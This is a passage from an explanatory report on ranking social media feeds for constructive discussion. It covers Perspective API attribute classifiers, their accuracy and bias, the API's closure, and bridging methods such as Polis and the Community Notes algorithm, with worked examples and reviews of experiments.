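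Alpha measures agreement between raters. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) ran two pilot studies with 40 online workers each. In the first, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the attributes. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

The researchers then tried a slower method with seven raters, hired through a staffing agency for ten weeks of part-time work. The raters discussed examples and helped revise the definitions in three training sessions. They then labelled comments on their own and met weekly to discuss hard cases. They labelled 11,973 reader comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Constructive comments are rare, so the researchers used an existing model to select comments likely to have the attributes.

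The table compares their agreement with that of ordinary crowd workers on an earlier dataset of similar size.

| Attribute | Crowd workers | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Compassion | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Respect | no data | 0.49 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Agreement improved for every attribute that could be compared, most of all for curiosity. But the trained raters still disagreed about reasoning more than half as often as chance would predict. Some of the improvement may come from differences between the two sets of comments. Raters who meet every week can also develop shared rating habits that outsiders wouldn't follow. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues note that alpha measures how closely raters agree, not how good their labels are.

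The raters' politics are a bigger worry, because the tool is supposed to help opposed groups get along. Six of the seven raters described themselves as liberal and the seventh preferred not to say. All lived in or around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. One admitted that it was hard to stay unbiased about comments involving very far-right politics. People may find an argument better reasoned when they agree with its conclusion. If so, a classifier trained on these labels would score conservative posts lower than equally well-argued liberal ones. A simple check would be to ask conservative raters to label a sample of the same comments.

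### Training the model and measuring its accuracy

Jigsaw combined these labels with ratings of comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, The New York Times and other sites, and used them to train an encoder version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. An encoder represents a text as a long list of numbers rather than writing new text. A final layer then computes the score from those numbers, as in the emotion models. Jigsaw used parameter-efficient tuning, which adjusts only a small part of the model and so takes much less computation than retraining all of it.

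Jigsaw kept some labelled comments out of the training data and used them to test the trained classifier. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random comment with the attribute than to a random comment without it. For example, three curious comments might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four others might score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a curious comment with one of the others. The curious comment scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

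The published values range from 0.86 for affinity to 0.97 for insult and identity attack. Respect and personal story also have very high values, perhaps because writers tend to signal them with obvious words such as "thank you" and "my".

AUC suits ranking because both depend only on the order of the scores. It also gives a rough idea of how many mistakes to expect. For example, if a feed ranks 50 posts by curiosity alone and five of them are curious, an AUC of 0.87 means each curious post has a 13% chance of ranking below any given one of the other 45. On average, it would rank below about six posts that aren't curious, if the feed is as easy to classify as the test comments.

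A high AUC doesn't make the scores themselves meaningful, which matters if a designer wants to hide every post above some threshold. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw scaled its toxicity scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Few real discussions are that toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a comment from an ordinary feed has a 70% chance of being toxic.

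### Length, swearing and dialect

The nuance classifier had an AUC of 0.88, slightly higher than those for reasoning and curiosity, but Stray and colleagues removed it from their experiment because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, which they attributed to poor training data. If most of the comments that raters called nuanced were also long, a model could do well by measuring little more than length. Its AUC would still be high on test comments from the same source, because they would share the pattern. A better test would be to add a paragraph of padding to a short comment and see whether its nuance score goes up.

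They also dropped the scores for profanity, sexually explicit content and flirtation, because these flagged too many constructive posts. For example, a profanity score might count against a post like "Holy shit, I finally understand how asylum appeals work, thank you", and a sexual content score might count against advice about contraception.

Some of the remaining scores overlap, so a long list of attributes can contain fewer separate measurements than it seems to. The researchers left out severe toxicity because its scores were almost identical to those for toxicity. They also averaged the scores for moral outrage, alienation and scapegoating into one, because the three rose and fell together so closely.

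Other errors affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, the toxicity model gave a high score to "I am a gay man". Jigsaw published this failure and held a public competition to reduce such bias, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. They also cite studies showing that the API wrongly flags African-American English and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

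If a feed demotes posts that score as toxic, these errors also demote posts by people who have attacked nobody. Outsiders can't trace the cause, because Jigsaw never published who its toxicity raters were or exactly how they worked. The dialect studies tested only toxicity scores, so they don't show whether the reasoning or respect scores have the same bias. Those scores might, if raters associate good reasoning with standard written English.

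The classifiers also score each comment without the conversation around it. According to Jigsaw, showing raters the previous comment changed a significant share of their toxicity labels. But giving the classifiers the same context didn't make them more accurate.

### The objection that tone scores punish justified anger

A feed that rewards a pleasant tone could favour people who are content with the way things are. People who have been wronged often have good reason to be angry, while those who benefit from the wrong can more easily stay polite. *Annotator in the Loop* gives "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity" as one example of moral outrage. The comment gives a reason and insults nobody in particular, but it would lose rank in a feed that subtracts points for moral outrage.

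The classifiers score anger and reasoning separately. The bus complaint might get 0.90 for moral outrage and 0.70 for reasoning, whereas "The council are scum" might get 0.90 and 0.02. A designer can therefore reward the reasoning and ignore the outrage. One of the two Jigsaw-based rankers that Stray and colleagues tested does this by raising posts for positive attributes and subtracting nothing for negative ones.

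This answers only part of the objection. The definition of reasoning excludes disrespect and provocation, so a rater who follows it shouldn't tag a rude post as reasoning, however good its argument. Some raters might mark down the bus complaint because it uses the word "cruel". The two scores are therefore less separate than they appear.

A post's rank also depends on how other posts score, so an angry post can fall without any penalty for anger. A vague reply such as "I feel the same, thank you for sharing" could score higher than the bus complaint on affinity, compassion and respect while adding nothing to the discussion. It would help to give reasoning more weight than the other attributes, and to collect new labels for reasoning under a definition that doesn't mention tone.

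Scores for moral outrage, alienation and scapegoating are also hard to interpret because they overlap. People who express outrage may also tend to belittle and scapegoat others, in which case a penalty for outrage would mostly affect hostile posts. Or the classifiers may be unable to tell "this decision is unjust" from "these people are worthless". To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to check the scores of posts that are angry about a decision but respectful towards the people on the other side.

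### Reranking news comments

Saltz and colleagues at Jigsaw tested whether readers notice a difference when comments are ordered by these scores. They recruited 500 American news readers and kept 460 after removing repeat entries and other poor-quality responses. The comments came from a New York Times opinion piece, "The Politics of Delusion Have Taken Hold" (1,317 comments), and the newspaper's list of the 100 best restaurants in New York (556 comments).

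The researchers divided the readers into four groups. One group saw ten comments in the newspaper's order, with the newest first. The other three each saw the ten comments that scored highest on one quality, either constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. A single classifier scored constructiveness here, using almost the same definition as the reasoning attribute. Everyone spent a minute or two with each set of comments in a mock-up of a phone screen, then answered questions about that set. The restaurant comments came first.

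The table gives the average answers for the political article. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the newspaper's order.

| Question | Scale | Newspaper's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a newcomer get hostile replies? | 1–5 | 4.53 | 4.16* | 4.14* |
| Would others treat you with respect? | 1–4 | 1.75 | 2.07* | 2.04 |
| Are the comments informative? | 1–4 | 2.13 | 2.65* | 2.69* |
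| Is the information trustworthy? | 1–4 | 1.89 | 2.33* | 2.35* |
| Are the comments interesting? | 1–4 | 2.21 | 2.59* | 2.63* |

The largest effect was on how informative the comments seemed, at more than half a standard deviation. Readers of the constructive comments also thought the commenters had a better attitude towards Republican voters (2.62 against 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 5), while no ranking significantly changed the perceived attitude towards Democratic voters. These results are mildly reassuring because the classifier might have learned from mostly liberal raters. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to any answer, and no ranking changed whether people expected to read such comments again.

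The restaurant article gave different results. Readers found constructive comments and personal stories more informative than the newspaper's selection, by 0.36 and 0.31 points, but did not find curious comments more informative. They wanted to know where to eat, and questions didn't help them. In the political discussion, some readers thought personal stories showed emotion or bias. A ranking that works for one subject may therefore not work for another.

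Several readers disliked long comments, which were most common in the constructive selection. One called them "a little exhausting". Length may also explain part of the benefit, because a longer comment has more room for information.

The experiment covered 14 outcomes across the two articles. Its statistical test corrected for comparing several rankings on one outcome, but not for the number of outcomes. With a strict correction for all 14, only the results for informativeness and trustworthiness in the political article would remain significant. The hostility result is particularly weak, since ranking had no significant effect on hostility in the combined analysis of both articles.

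Each ranking produced only one set of ten comments per article, so two or three unusually good comments could account for much of an effect. Adding participants wouldn't solve this problem, but repeating the study with dozens of articles would. The study also compared the rankings with the newest comments rather than the most popular ones, so it doesn't show whether ranking by constructiveness works better than ranking by likes.

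The study measured what people thought of a comment section straight after a short visit, but not how they felt about the other party. When Stray and colleagues raised posts with high positive scores in real feeds, polarisation fell slightly but not significantly, as the Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* emphasises. Yahoo! JAPAN has used a constructiveness score to rank comments on its news site.

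### Prompting a general model or training a classifier

A designer can now ask a general language model, "How compassionate is this post, from 0 to 1?" instead of training a classifier. This needs no labelled examples to start, and the designer can change the definition by editing the prompt, without having people rate posts again. A designer worried that justified anger will lower a post's score could tell the model to ignore tone when it scores reasoning.

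Slides from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Orienting AI Toward Peace Beyond Moderation* (2023) compare the two approaches on the Dignity Index, which rates political speech from 1 (contempt) to 8 (dignity). Human raters were off by 0.52 points on average, with individual raters ranging from 0.28 to 0.84. Claude, a general model prompted without examples, was off by 0.80. BERT, an older and much smaller model trained for the task, was off by about the same amount, 0.79. The most accurate model was Mistral 7B, which had further training on the index and was off by 0.64.

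These models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable, so the exact ranking is out of date. The advantage of training may last longer, because examples can teach a model how the raters apply the scale, including any bias they share.

Small classifiers are still better when posts must be scored quickly. Stray and colleagues had to return a reordered feed within half a second, so that the delay would be the same for every group. Two of their rankers therefore used a small trained model to find the political posts in a user's feed, while GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, general models from OpenAI, scored replacement posts in the background in advance. In one of these rankers, the GPT model answered a single prompt with 25 entries about each post, including whether it was sarcastic, conspiratorial or likely to provoke outrage.

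A prompt is so easy to write that researchers may not check whether it works. The ranker that estimated posts' appeal to both parties used a small model to detect political posts and a prompted model to score their appeal. The small model correctly classified 89% of the human-labelled posts held back from training, but the researchers did not systematically check the prompted model in this way. A prompted model needs no labelled training data, but researchers still need human labels to test it.

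Designers can also combine the approaches by having a large model label many posts and then training a small, fast one on those labels. Jigsaw reports that models trained this way often have hidden flaws, especially bias involving people's identities. The small model can be accurate overall but less accurate on posts that mention a particular group.

### The closure of the Perspective API

The Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced, that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement.

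Many researchers depended on the service, which was free and fast. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined it, including 50 that used it to measure online discussions. After the closure, nobody will be able to check those scores by rerunning the same text through the API.

Even while the service was running, repeat measurements were unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the toxicity model without publishing version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored one widely used collection of texts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the same answers also changed the ranking of language models in a public safety benchmark. A researcher who compared a feed's toxicity in two different years could therefore have mistaken an update to the API for a change in people's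 behaviour.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Anyone who builds a new toxicity classifier can compare its scores with these. But the archive covers only six standard attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. It has no scores for the seven positive attributes or for moral outrage or alienation.

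This is a particular problem for prosocial ranking because researchers who want to repeat the two Jigsaw-based arms of Stray and colleagues' experiment will need new classifiers, which may order posts differently even if they are just as accurate. Two classifiers with an AUC of 0.87 can make mistakes on different posts. If a new experiment produces a different result, the cause could be the classifier, the platform or the year.

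The dataset of 11,973 labelled comments will outlast the API because it is hosted separately, on the project's GitHub page, Conversation AI. Researchers can use it to train and test replacement classifiers for reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage. It has no labels for affinity, personal story, fearmongering, stereotyping or scapegoating, so those would need new raters.

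The alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed all detect harmful content, and each has drawbacks. Detoxify, a free program trained on Jigsaw's data, treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intention. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name, which could repeat the problem with Perspective. Newer models such as Llama Guard accept a written definition of what to look for, so their results depend on the wording of the prompt.

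For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that researchers can download and keep, with clearly numbered versions. They say that anyone who prompts a language model to judge toxicity should publish the prompt and settings. They also ask Jigsaw to release its models and rating instructions, or to hand the project to another organisation. Meta similarly handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down.

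## Scoring approval across opposed groups

Diverse approval uses readers' responses to a post, so it needs no definition of compassion or good reasoning, unlike a classifier that scores the post's wording for constructive attributes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces its use to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. Polis and Community Notes on X later developed their own versions, and Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

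### The minimum rule and Polis's product

Suppose 95% of Democrats like post A but only 20% of Republicans do, while 55% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans like post B. If the parties are the same size, post A has the higher average approval, by 57.5% to 52.5%. The minimum rule instead gives each post the approval rate of whichever party likes it less, so post B wins by 50% to 20%. Konya and colleagues call this max-min agreement:

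Score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Here a₁ is the share of group 1 that approves of the item, and so on for all k groups. Under this rule, post A's score rises only if more Republicans approve of it, so winning over the remaining 5% of Democrats would not help.

Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates instead of taking the lowest. Its developers call the result group-informed consensus:

Score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ, where P = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

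P estimates the probability that a member of the group agrees with a statement. Adding 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total number of votes keeps P from being extreme when few people have voted. P is 3/4 if a group casts two votes and both agree, and 99/100 if it casts 98 and all agree. Polis forms the groups by clustering people who vote alike, so participants don't have to state a party affiliation.

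The table adds a third post and leaves out the correction for small numbers.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 20% | 0.19 |
| B | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% | 0.28 |
| C | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 45% | 0.41 |

Both bridging formulas rank post A last, but they put different posts first. The minimum puts B first because its approval among Republicans is five points higher than C's, although C is far more popular with Democrats. The product puts C first. A designer who cares most about never imposing one side's favourites on the other would choose the minimum, while one who also wants popular posts might choose the product.

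The minimum works less well with many groups, because a single low figure decides the result. If a statement has 60% support in each of 20 groups and ten people from each group vote on it, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one group will show support of 30% or less just because of who happened to vote.

Konya and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. Participants couldn't vote on every statement, so software predicted the missing votes from the existing ones. Groups were defined by traits such as age, gender and religiosity, and one wrong prediction for a small group could eliminate a statement that both Israelis and Palestinians supported. The researchers therefore also accepted statements that did well under a version of the Community Notes algorithm. A language model then condensed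 the selected statements into clearer ones, and each final statement had at least 84% support on every side. The participants already worked for peace, so agreement was probably easier to find than among the general public.

### The Community Notes algorithm

A platform seldom knows how its users vote, so X's Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, infers opposing viewpoints from how people rate notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The system ranks notes, but the same method could rank posts, using likes in place of ratings.

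Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the method, which is a form of matrix factorisation. The ratings form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, because people rate only a small fraction of the notes. According to *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, a rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm tries to reproduce the filled cells from a few numbers per rater and per note:

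Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean, μ, is the same for every rating and reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for lenient raters. The note term, iₙ, is higher for notes that people rate well whatever their viewpoint. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ for the rater and fₙ for the note, can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when the signs match and lowers it when they differ.

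The program estimates each person's factor from ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. It starts with provisional values and repeatedly adjusts them to bring its predictions closer to the actual ratings. Two people who keep giving the same notes opposite ratings end up with factors of opposite sign, because this reduces the prediction errors. Meta's page about its own version, *Community Notes*, similarly describes differences in past ratings as a clue that contributors have different views.

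The factors capture whatever divides raters most, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, so they needn't correspond to party politics. Each rater and each note has only one factor. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes this as a precaution against overfitting, since a more flexible model might fit chance patterns in the data. With only one factor, the algorithm can miss a divide that cuts across the main one, such as a disagreement about vaccines within a party.

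### Why the note term has a larger penalty

The program minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty for large values, known as regularisation:

Total = Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The penalty on the note term is five times as large as the penalty on the viewpoint factor, which matters when either could explain the same ratings. Suppose only left-wing contributors have rated a note, and all of them found it helpful. The note might be good, or they might like it just because it attacks a Republican. With these penalties, the program attributes most of the approval to viewpoint until right-wing contributors have rated the note too.

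The following example assumes that μ is 0.30, that all rater terms are 0, and that left-wing raters have a factor of +1 and right-wing raters −1. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proves that, once the raters' values are fixed, exactly one pair of values for a note minimises the total. It is the solution of two equations:

(n + 0.15) × iₙ + Σfᵤ × fₙ = Σy

Σfᵤ × iₙ + (Σfᵤ² + 0.03) × fₙ = Σ(fᵤ × y)

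Here n is the number of raters, and y is what remains of each rating after subtracting the global mean and the rater term. In this example, y is 0.7 for "helpful" and −0.3 for "not helpful".

Suppose 36 left-wing raters find a note helpful and four right-wing raters don't. Then Σfᵤ is 36 − 4 = 32, Σy is 36 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 24, and Σ(fᵤ × y) is 36 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 26.4. The equations become:

40.15 × iₙ + 32 × fₙ = 24

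32 × iₙ + 40.03 × fₙ = 26.4

The solution is iₙ = 0.20 and fₙ = 0.50. The predicted ratings fit well, at 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for the left and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for the right. The table compares this one-sided note with two others.

| Note | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Share helpful | Viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
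| Shared | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 78% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| New | 10 of 10 | no raters yet | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 |

X displays a note if its note term is at least 0.40, so only the shared note would appear. Before March 2022, X required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Under that rule, X would have shown the other two notes but not the shared one.

For the new note, the program has 0.70 left to explain in the ratings. It assigns about five-sixths of this to viewpoint and the rest to the note term, in line with the penalties. With equal penalties, each would have received about 0.35, close to the threshold. If ten right-wing raters then rate the note and eight find it helpful, its note term rises to 0.60 and X displays it. If none of the ten find it helpful, the term rises only to 0.20.

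### The note term is not a minimum

The formula sets no minimum level of support from either side, although X's description suggests that a note needs support from both. In this example, the note term is roughly the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the global mean. Each side has equal weight even if one supplies most of the raters, but high approval from one side can still offset low approval from the other.

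If 20 people on each side rated posts A and B, the posts' note terms would be about 0.27 and 0.22, so post A would rank first, as it does with a simple average. A note that all 20 left-wing raters but only nine of the 20 right-wing raters found helpful would score 0.42 and pass the threshold, although most right-wing raters rejected it.

X's system also filters notes and raters, so a real note with these ratings might not appear. Bertani and colleagues list three filters: a note needs at least five ratings, a rater must have made at least ten ratings before theirs count, and the system removes raters who systematically depart from the consensus. The last filter may exclude vandals, but it could also exclude honest dissenters.

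Konya and colleagues dealt with one-sided support by preferring statements with both a high note term and a viewpoint factor near 0. They treated the two values as coordinates and measured each statement's distance from an ideal point with a factor of 0 and a note term of 2. If votes are coded as 1 and −1, as they were in that work, and μ is 0, post A is about 2.00 from the ideal point and post B about 1.95. Post B is closer to that point, so it again ranks slightly ahead. A platform that applied the Community Notes algorithm to posts would probably need a similar correction, because a feed has to rank every post and can't withhold the doubtful ones.

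### Evidence from Community Notes

Bertani and colleagues studied the 28 February 2022 switch from majority voting. They compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 English-language notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps.

The researchers also checked this without the algorithm's estimates, by mapping who rated whose notes positively or negatively. Contributors became more critical of each other, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%. But the criticism followed party lines less closely, and a measure of how cleanly contributors split into two hostile groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

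One possible explanation is that the new rule changed people's incentives. A banner told contributors that majority rule no longer decided which notes appeared, so they had less reason to vote as a bloc. Contributors must also earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Bertani and colleagues suggest that "not helpful" is the easier rating to get right, because one obvious flaw is enough to justify it, while a "helpful" rating requires checking the sources.

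However, the study had no control group, and the platform and its volunteers changed in other ways over the same months. The pattern held among people who contributed in both periods, so new arrivals can't fully explain it. But those people may have responded to the Ukraine war or the approaching midterm elections rather than to the algorithm.

The evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). The sample also included notes that X never displayed, so the scores reflect what people wrote more than how well the algorithm selected notes.

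Requiring broad approval also leaves many posts without a visible note. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note display one. The note appears on average 26 hours after the post, whereas half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. According to a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticism of such delays led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

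By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI writes better notes about the same posts, because the programs may choose posts with errors that are easier to correct.

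Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, support letting AI write notes but argue that people should still decide which ones are helpful. If a language model also rated the notes, a high score would no longer show that people on both sides had approved of the note.

### Estimating approval with a language model

A feed must sometimes rank new posts before anyone has rated them. Researchers outside the platforms also usually can't see which party's supporters liked a post. The Diverse Approval ranker that Stray and colleagues tested therefore used a language model to guess this.

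GPT-4o-mini used the text of each political post to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find it. The lower estimate became the post's score, as under the minimum rule. A post needed a score of at least 3 to qualify, and the ranker was more likely to add higher-scoring posts to people's feeds.

In a hypothetical example, the inflammatory post about the immigration bill might get 5 for the party it flatters and 1 for the party it insults. Its score would be the lower number, 1. The measured post might get 3 and 4, so its score of 3 would just meet the threshold. A report on new rules for airline refunds might get 4 for both parties, making it a better candidate than either post. Averaging the two numbers would give the inflammatory post a 3, enough to pass the same threshold.

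Without systematic validation, nobody knows how closely the scorer's estimates match the views of real Democrats and Republicans. The model may rely on a stereotype of the average Republican, and even an accurate average would miss the wide differences within the party. Posts that engage both parties also aren't necessarily valuable, since a scandal could interest both without helping them understand each other. And a ranker that picks the highest scores from a large pool will tend to pick posts that the model has overrated.

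Such mistakes may have done less damage because the ranker drew its posts from a fixed list of sources, which included news organisations without a strong political slant, civil society groups, state governors and members of Congress. But the fixed list also makes it harder to tell what the approval scores contributed. Random posts from the same list might have had much the same effect, and the experiment had no comparison group that was shown them.

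### Controversial topics

Ranking by diverse approval can also push whole subjects far down the feed. Suppose 70% of each party likes a pie recipe, while a careful explanation of abortion law gets 45% from one party and 38% from the other. The minimum rule scores the recipe 70 and the explanation 38, so the recipe ranks higher. It would also rank dozens of mediocre recipes above the best article on abortion, because people who disagree about abortion rarely like the same article about it.

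Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, examined bridging with a dataset of 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links but also lower the rank of links about controversial topics. "Censors" is a strong word, since the links would still exist, but a user who reads only the top of a feed might never see them.

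The two results may be connected. If links about controversial topics come from less reliable sites on average, moving them down raises the average quality of the top-ranked links, even if bridging does not separate good articles from bad ones on the same subject. Comparing links within each topic would show how much of the improvement remains.

Community Notes has a similar weakness. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* analysed more than a year of data from X and concluded that the features that make the system credible also make it less effective on polarising content. Meta uses the same open-source algorithm for its notes in the United States, so they probably have the same problem. A disputed claim about an election may need a correction more than most posts, but be among the least likely to get one that both sides accept.

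Milli and colleagues suggest taking topics into account. A system could compare each link only with others on the same subject. The abortion explainer, with a minimum of 38%, would then no longer be ranked against recipes, and it would rank well above an attack piece on abortion that 80% of one party and 3% of the other like.

This requires a sensible list of topics. If "politics" is a single topic, articles about road repairs will push out articles about abortion, just as recipes did. If the topics are very narrow, some will contain only two or three links, and ranking first among them will mean little. The designer must also decide separately how much of the feed each topic should get, because the approval scores can't determine that.

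*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining bridging with "balancing", which gives each community a fair share of attention even when its views don't appeal to others. It also proposes labelling posts to show which communities broadly accept them and which are divided over them. Readers could then see when a popular post has support only within one camp.

### Effects on consensus and accuracy

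None of this shows how a feed ranked by diverse approval affects its readers. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) ran an experiment on this with artificial feeds in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. The abstract of a newer version, which they presented at the CHI conference in 2026, reports the same main conclusions. The detailed figures here come from the 2024 version.

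In the first stage, 497 Americans could upvote, downvote or pass on each of 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that later turned out true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. People upvoted 57% of the posts that supported their existing belief and 24% of those that opposed it. Upvotes therefore largely reflect agreement, but people also upvote some arguments for the other side, and diverse approval depends on those upvotes.

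In the second stage, 995 other people stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five rankings:

- **Random:** three posts chosen by chance.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, whether up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
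- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even balance between liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over, which might contain inconvenient facts.

To measure consensus, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how much the spread of their beliefs had changed. They estimated how often a group from one condition would move closer to consensus than a group from another, with 50% meaning no difference. They compared accuracy on the three predictions in the same way, both for the group's average belief and for individuals.

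| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement, the condition most like an ordinary feed, but less than the other three conditions, including random selection. Burton and colleagues call this partial support for their hypothesis. The standard they had set in advance was lenient, since bridging only had to do better than any one alternative more than 51% of the time, on average across the topics.

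Bridging did somewhat worse on accuracy than intelligence-based ranking, which is explicitly designed to improve it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based algorithm improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 figures, intelligence-based ranking beat random ranking and personalised engagement but did much worse than ranking by total votes.

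The personalised engagement feed produced less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any other condition, but its readers gave their posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. A platform that judged these feeds by users' immediate reactions would therefore have chosen this one.

The formula the experiment used for bridging may partly explain why bridging performed poorly. It rewarded posts for how evenly their upvotes were split rather than how many they had, so a post with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives. The minimum rule would rank the second post higher. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this formula than against rewarding diverse approval in general.

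The small number of posts is another weakness. The bridging and engagement conditions each used one set of three posts per topic, shown to everyone in that condition. If those posts happened to argue for the prediction that came true, the whole condition would look accurate. Drawing thousands of groups from about 200 people per condition can't fix this. Burton and colleagues avoided ordinary significance tests because, with enough draws, any difference would look significant. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* also stresses that the effects varied greatly by topic.

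Advocates of bridging want people to disagree with less hostility, not to hold the same opinions, so consensus is also an imperfect measure of its success. The experiment didn't measure how liberals and conservatives felt about each other. On factual questions, consensus can be harmful, since people may converge on the wrong answer. Burton and colleagues give the example of forecasting sea-level rise, where a range of views with an accurate average would be more useful than agreement on a false figure.

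The data from the first stage are public and record how people of known political leaning voted on all 72 posts. Researchers could also use them to test a language model, by asking it to predict each side's approval and comparing its predictions with the votes. This would be a small, inexpensive first test of the kind of scorer that the Diverse Approval ranker used.

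## Turning the scores into an ordered feed

A post may have a dozen scores but gets only one position in the feed. Position matters because people pay most attention to the top. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) measured this on a feed of posts about research papers. Users were about four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never rose above fifth. The feed shows the newest posts first, so the gap probably comes mostly from position rather than the posts' appeal.

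The easiest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum like the one platforms already use for engagement.

### Two published sets of weights

Stray and colleagues published the weights for both of their Jigsaw-based rankers. The first, Uprank Bridging, takes the plain average of six constructive attributes. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, starts from the same average and subtracts two groups of negative attributes:

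Score = constructive − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" is the researchers' name for the group that includes fearmongering and stereotyping. Written out for each attribute, the weights are:

| Attributes | Group | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, affinity, personal story | Constructive | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
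| Fearmongering, stereotyping | Persuasion | 0 | −1/6 each |
| Moral outrage, alienation, scapegoating | Persuasion | 0 | −1/18 each |
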